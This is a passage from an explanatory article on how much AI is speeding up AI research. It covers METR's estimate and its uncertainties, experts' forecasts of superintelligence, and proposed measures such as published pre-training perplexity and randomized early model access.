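The doubling is still more than some close observers expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. 80,000 Hours reports that he now says he was seriously wrong and sees the assessment as a big reason to expect superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year. Both predict further acceleration, which METR considers a significant risk but hasn't measured.

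According to a translation on uncutnews.ch, METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too low or too high. The true acceleration may be greater if signs of a further rise in some growth rates are real, or if AI takes over more research tasks. It may be smaller if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration. That last possibility, together with the lower figure for all developers, is the best reason to suspect that 1.9 is too high for AI progress as a whole.

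### Measures that could separate the causes

In late November, OpenAI published how the pre-training perplexity of its models has changed over time and called on other companies to do the same. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed this as a way to track the pace of AI development. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A value of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The corrected scaling law predicts a perplexity of 7.2 for Chinchilla and 6.8 with ten times the compute.

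Companies can raise a benchmark score by buying practice questions, but they would find it harder to lower perplexity this way, provided they keep the test text out of the training data. However, perplexity covers only pre-training, and much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which happens later in training. Perplexity also falls with either better algorithms or more compute, so companies would need to report each model's training compute alongside it. If perplexity fell faster while training compute grew at its old rate, better software or data would have to be the cause.

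That would not show whether people or AI had found the improvements. To find out, a company could give randomly chosen research teams access to its newest model several months before the others. Both groups would keep the same experiment budgets, and the company would compare how much training compute each team's discoveries saved. The teams with early access would probably share ideas with the rest, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.
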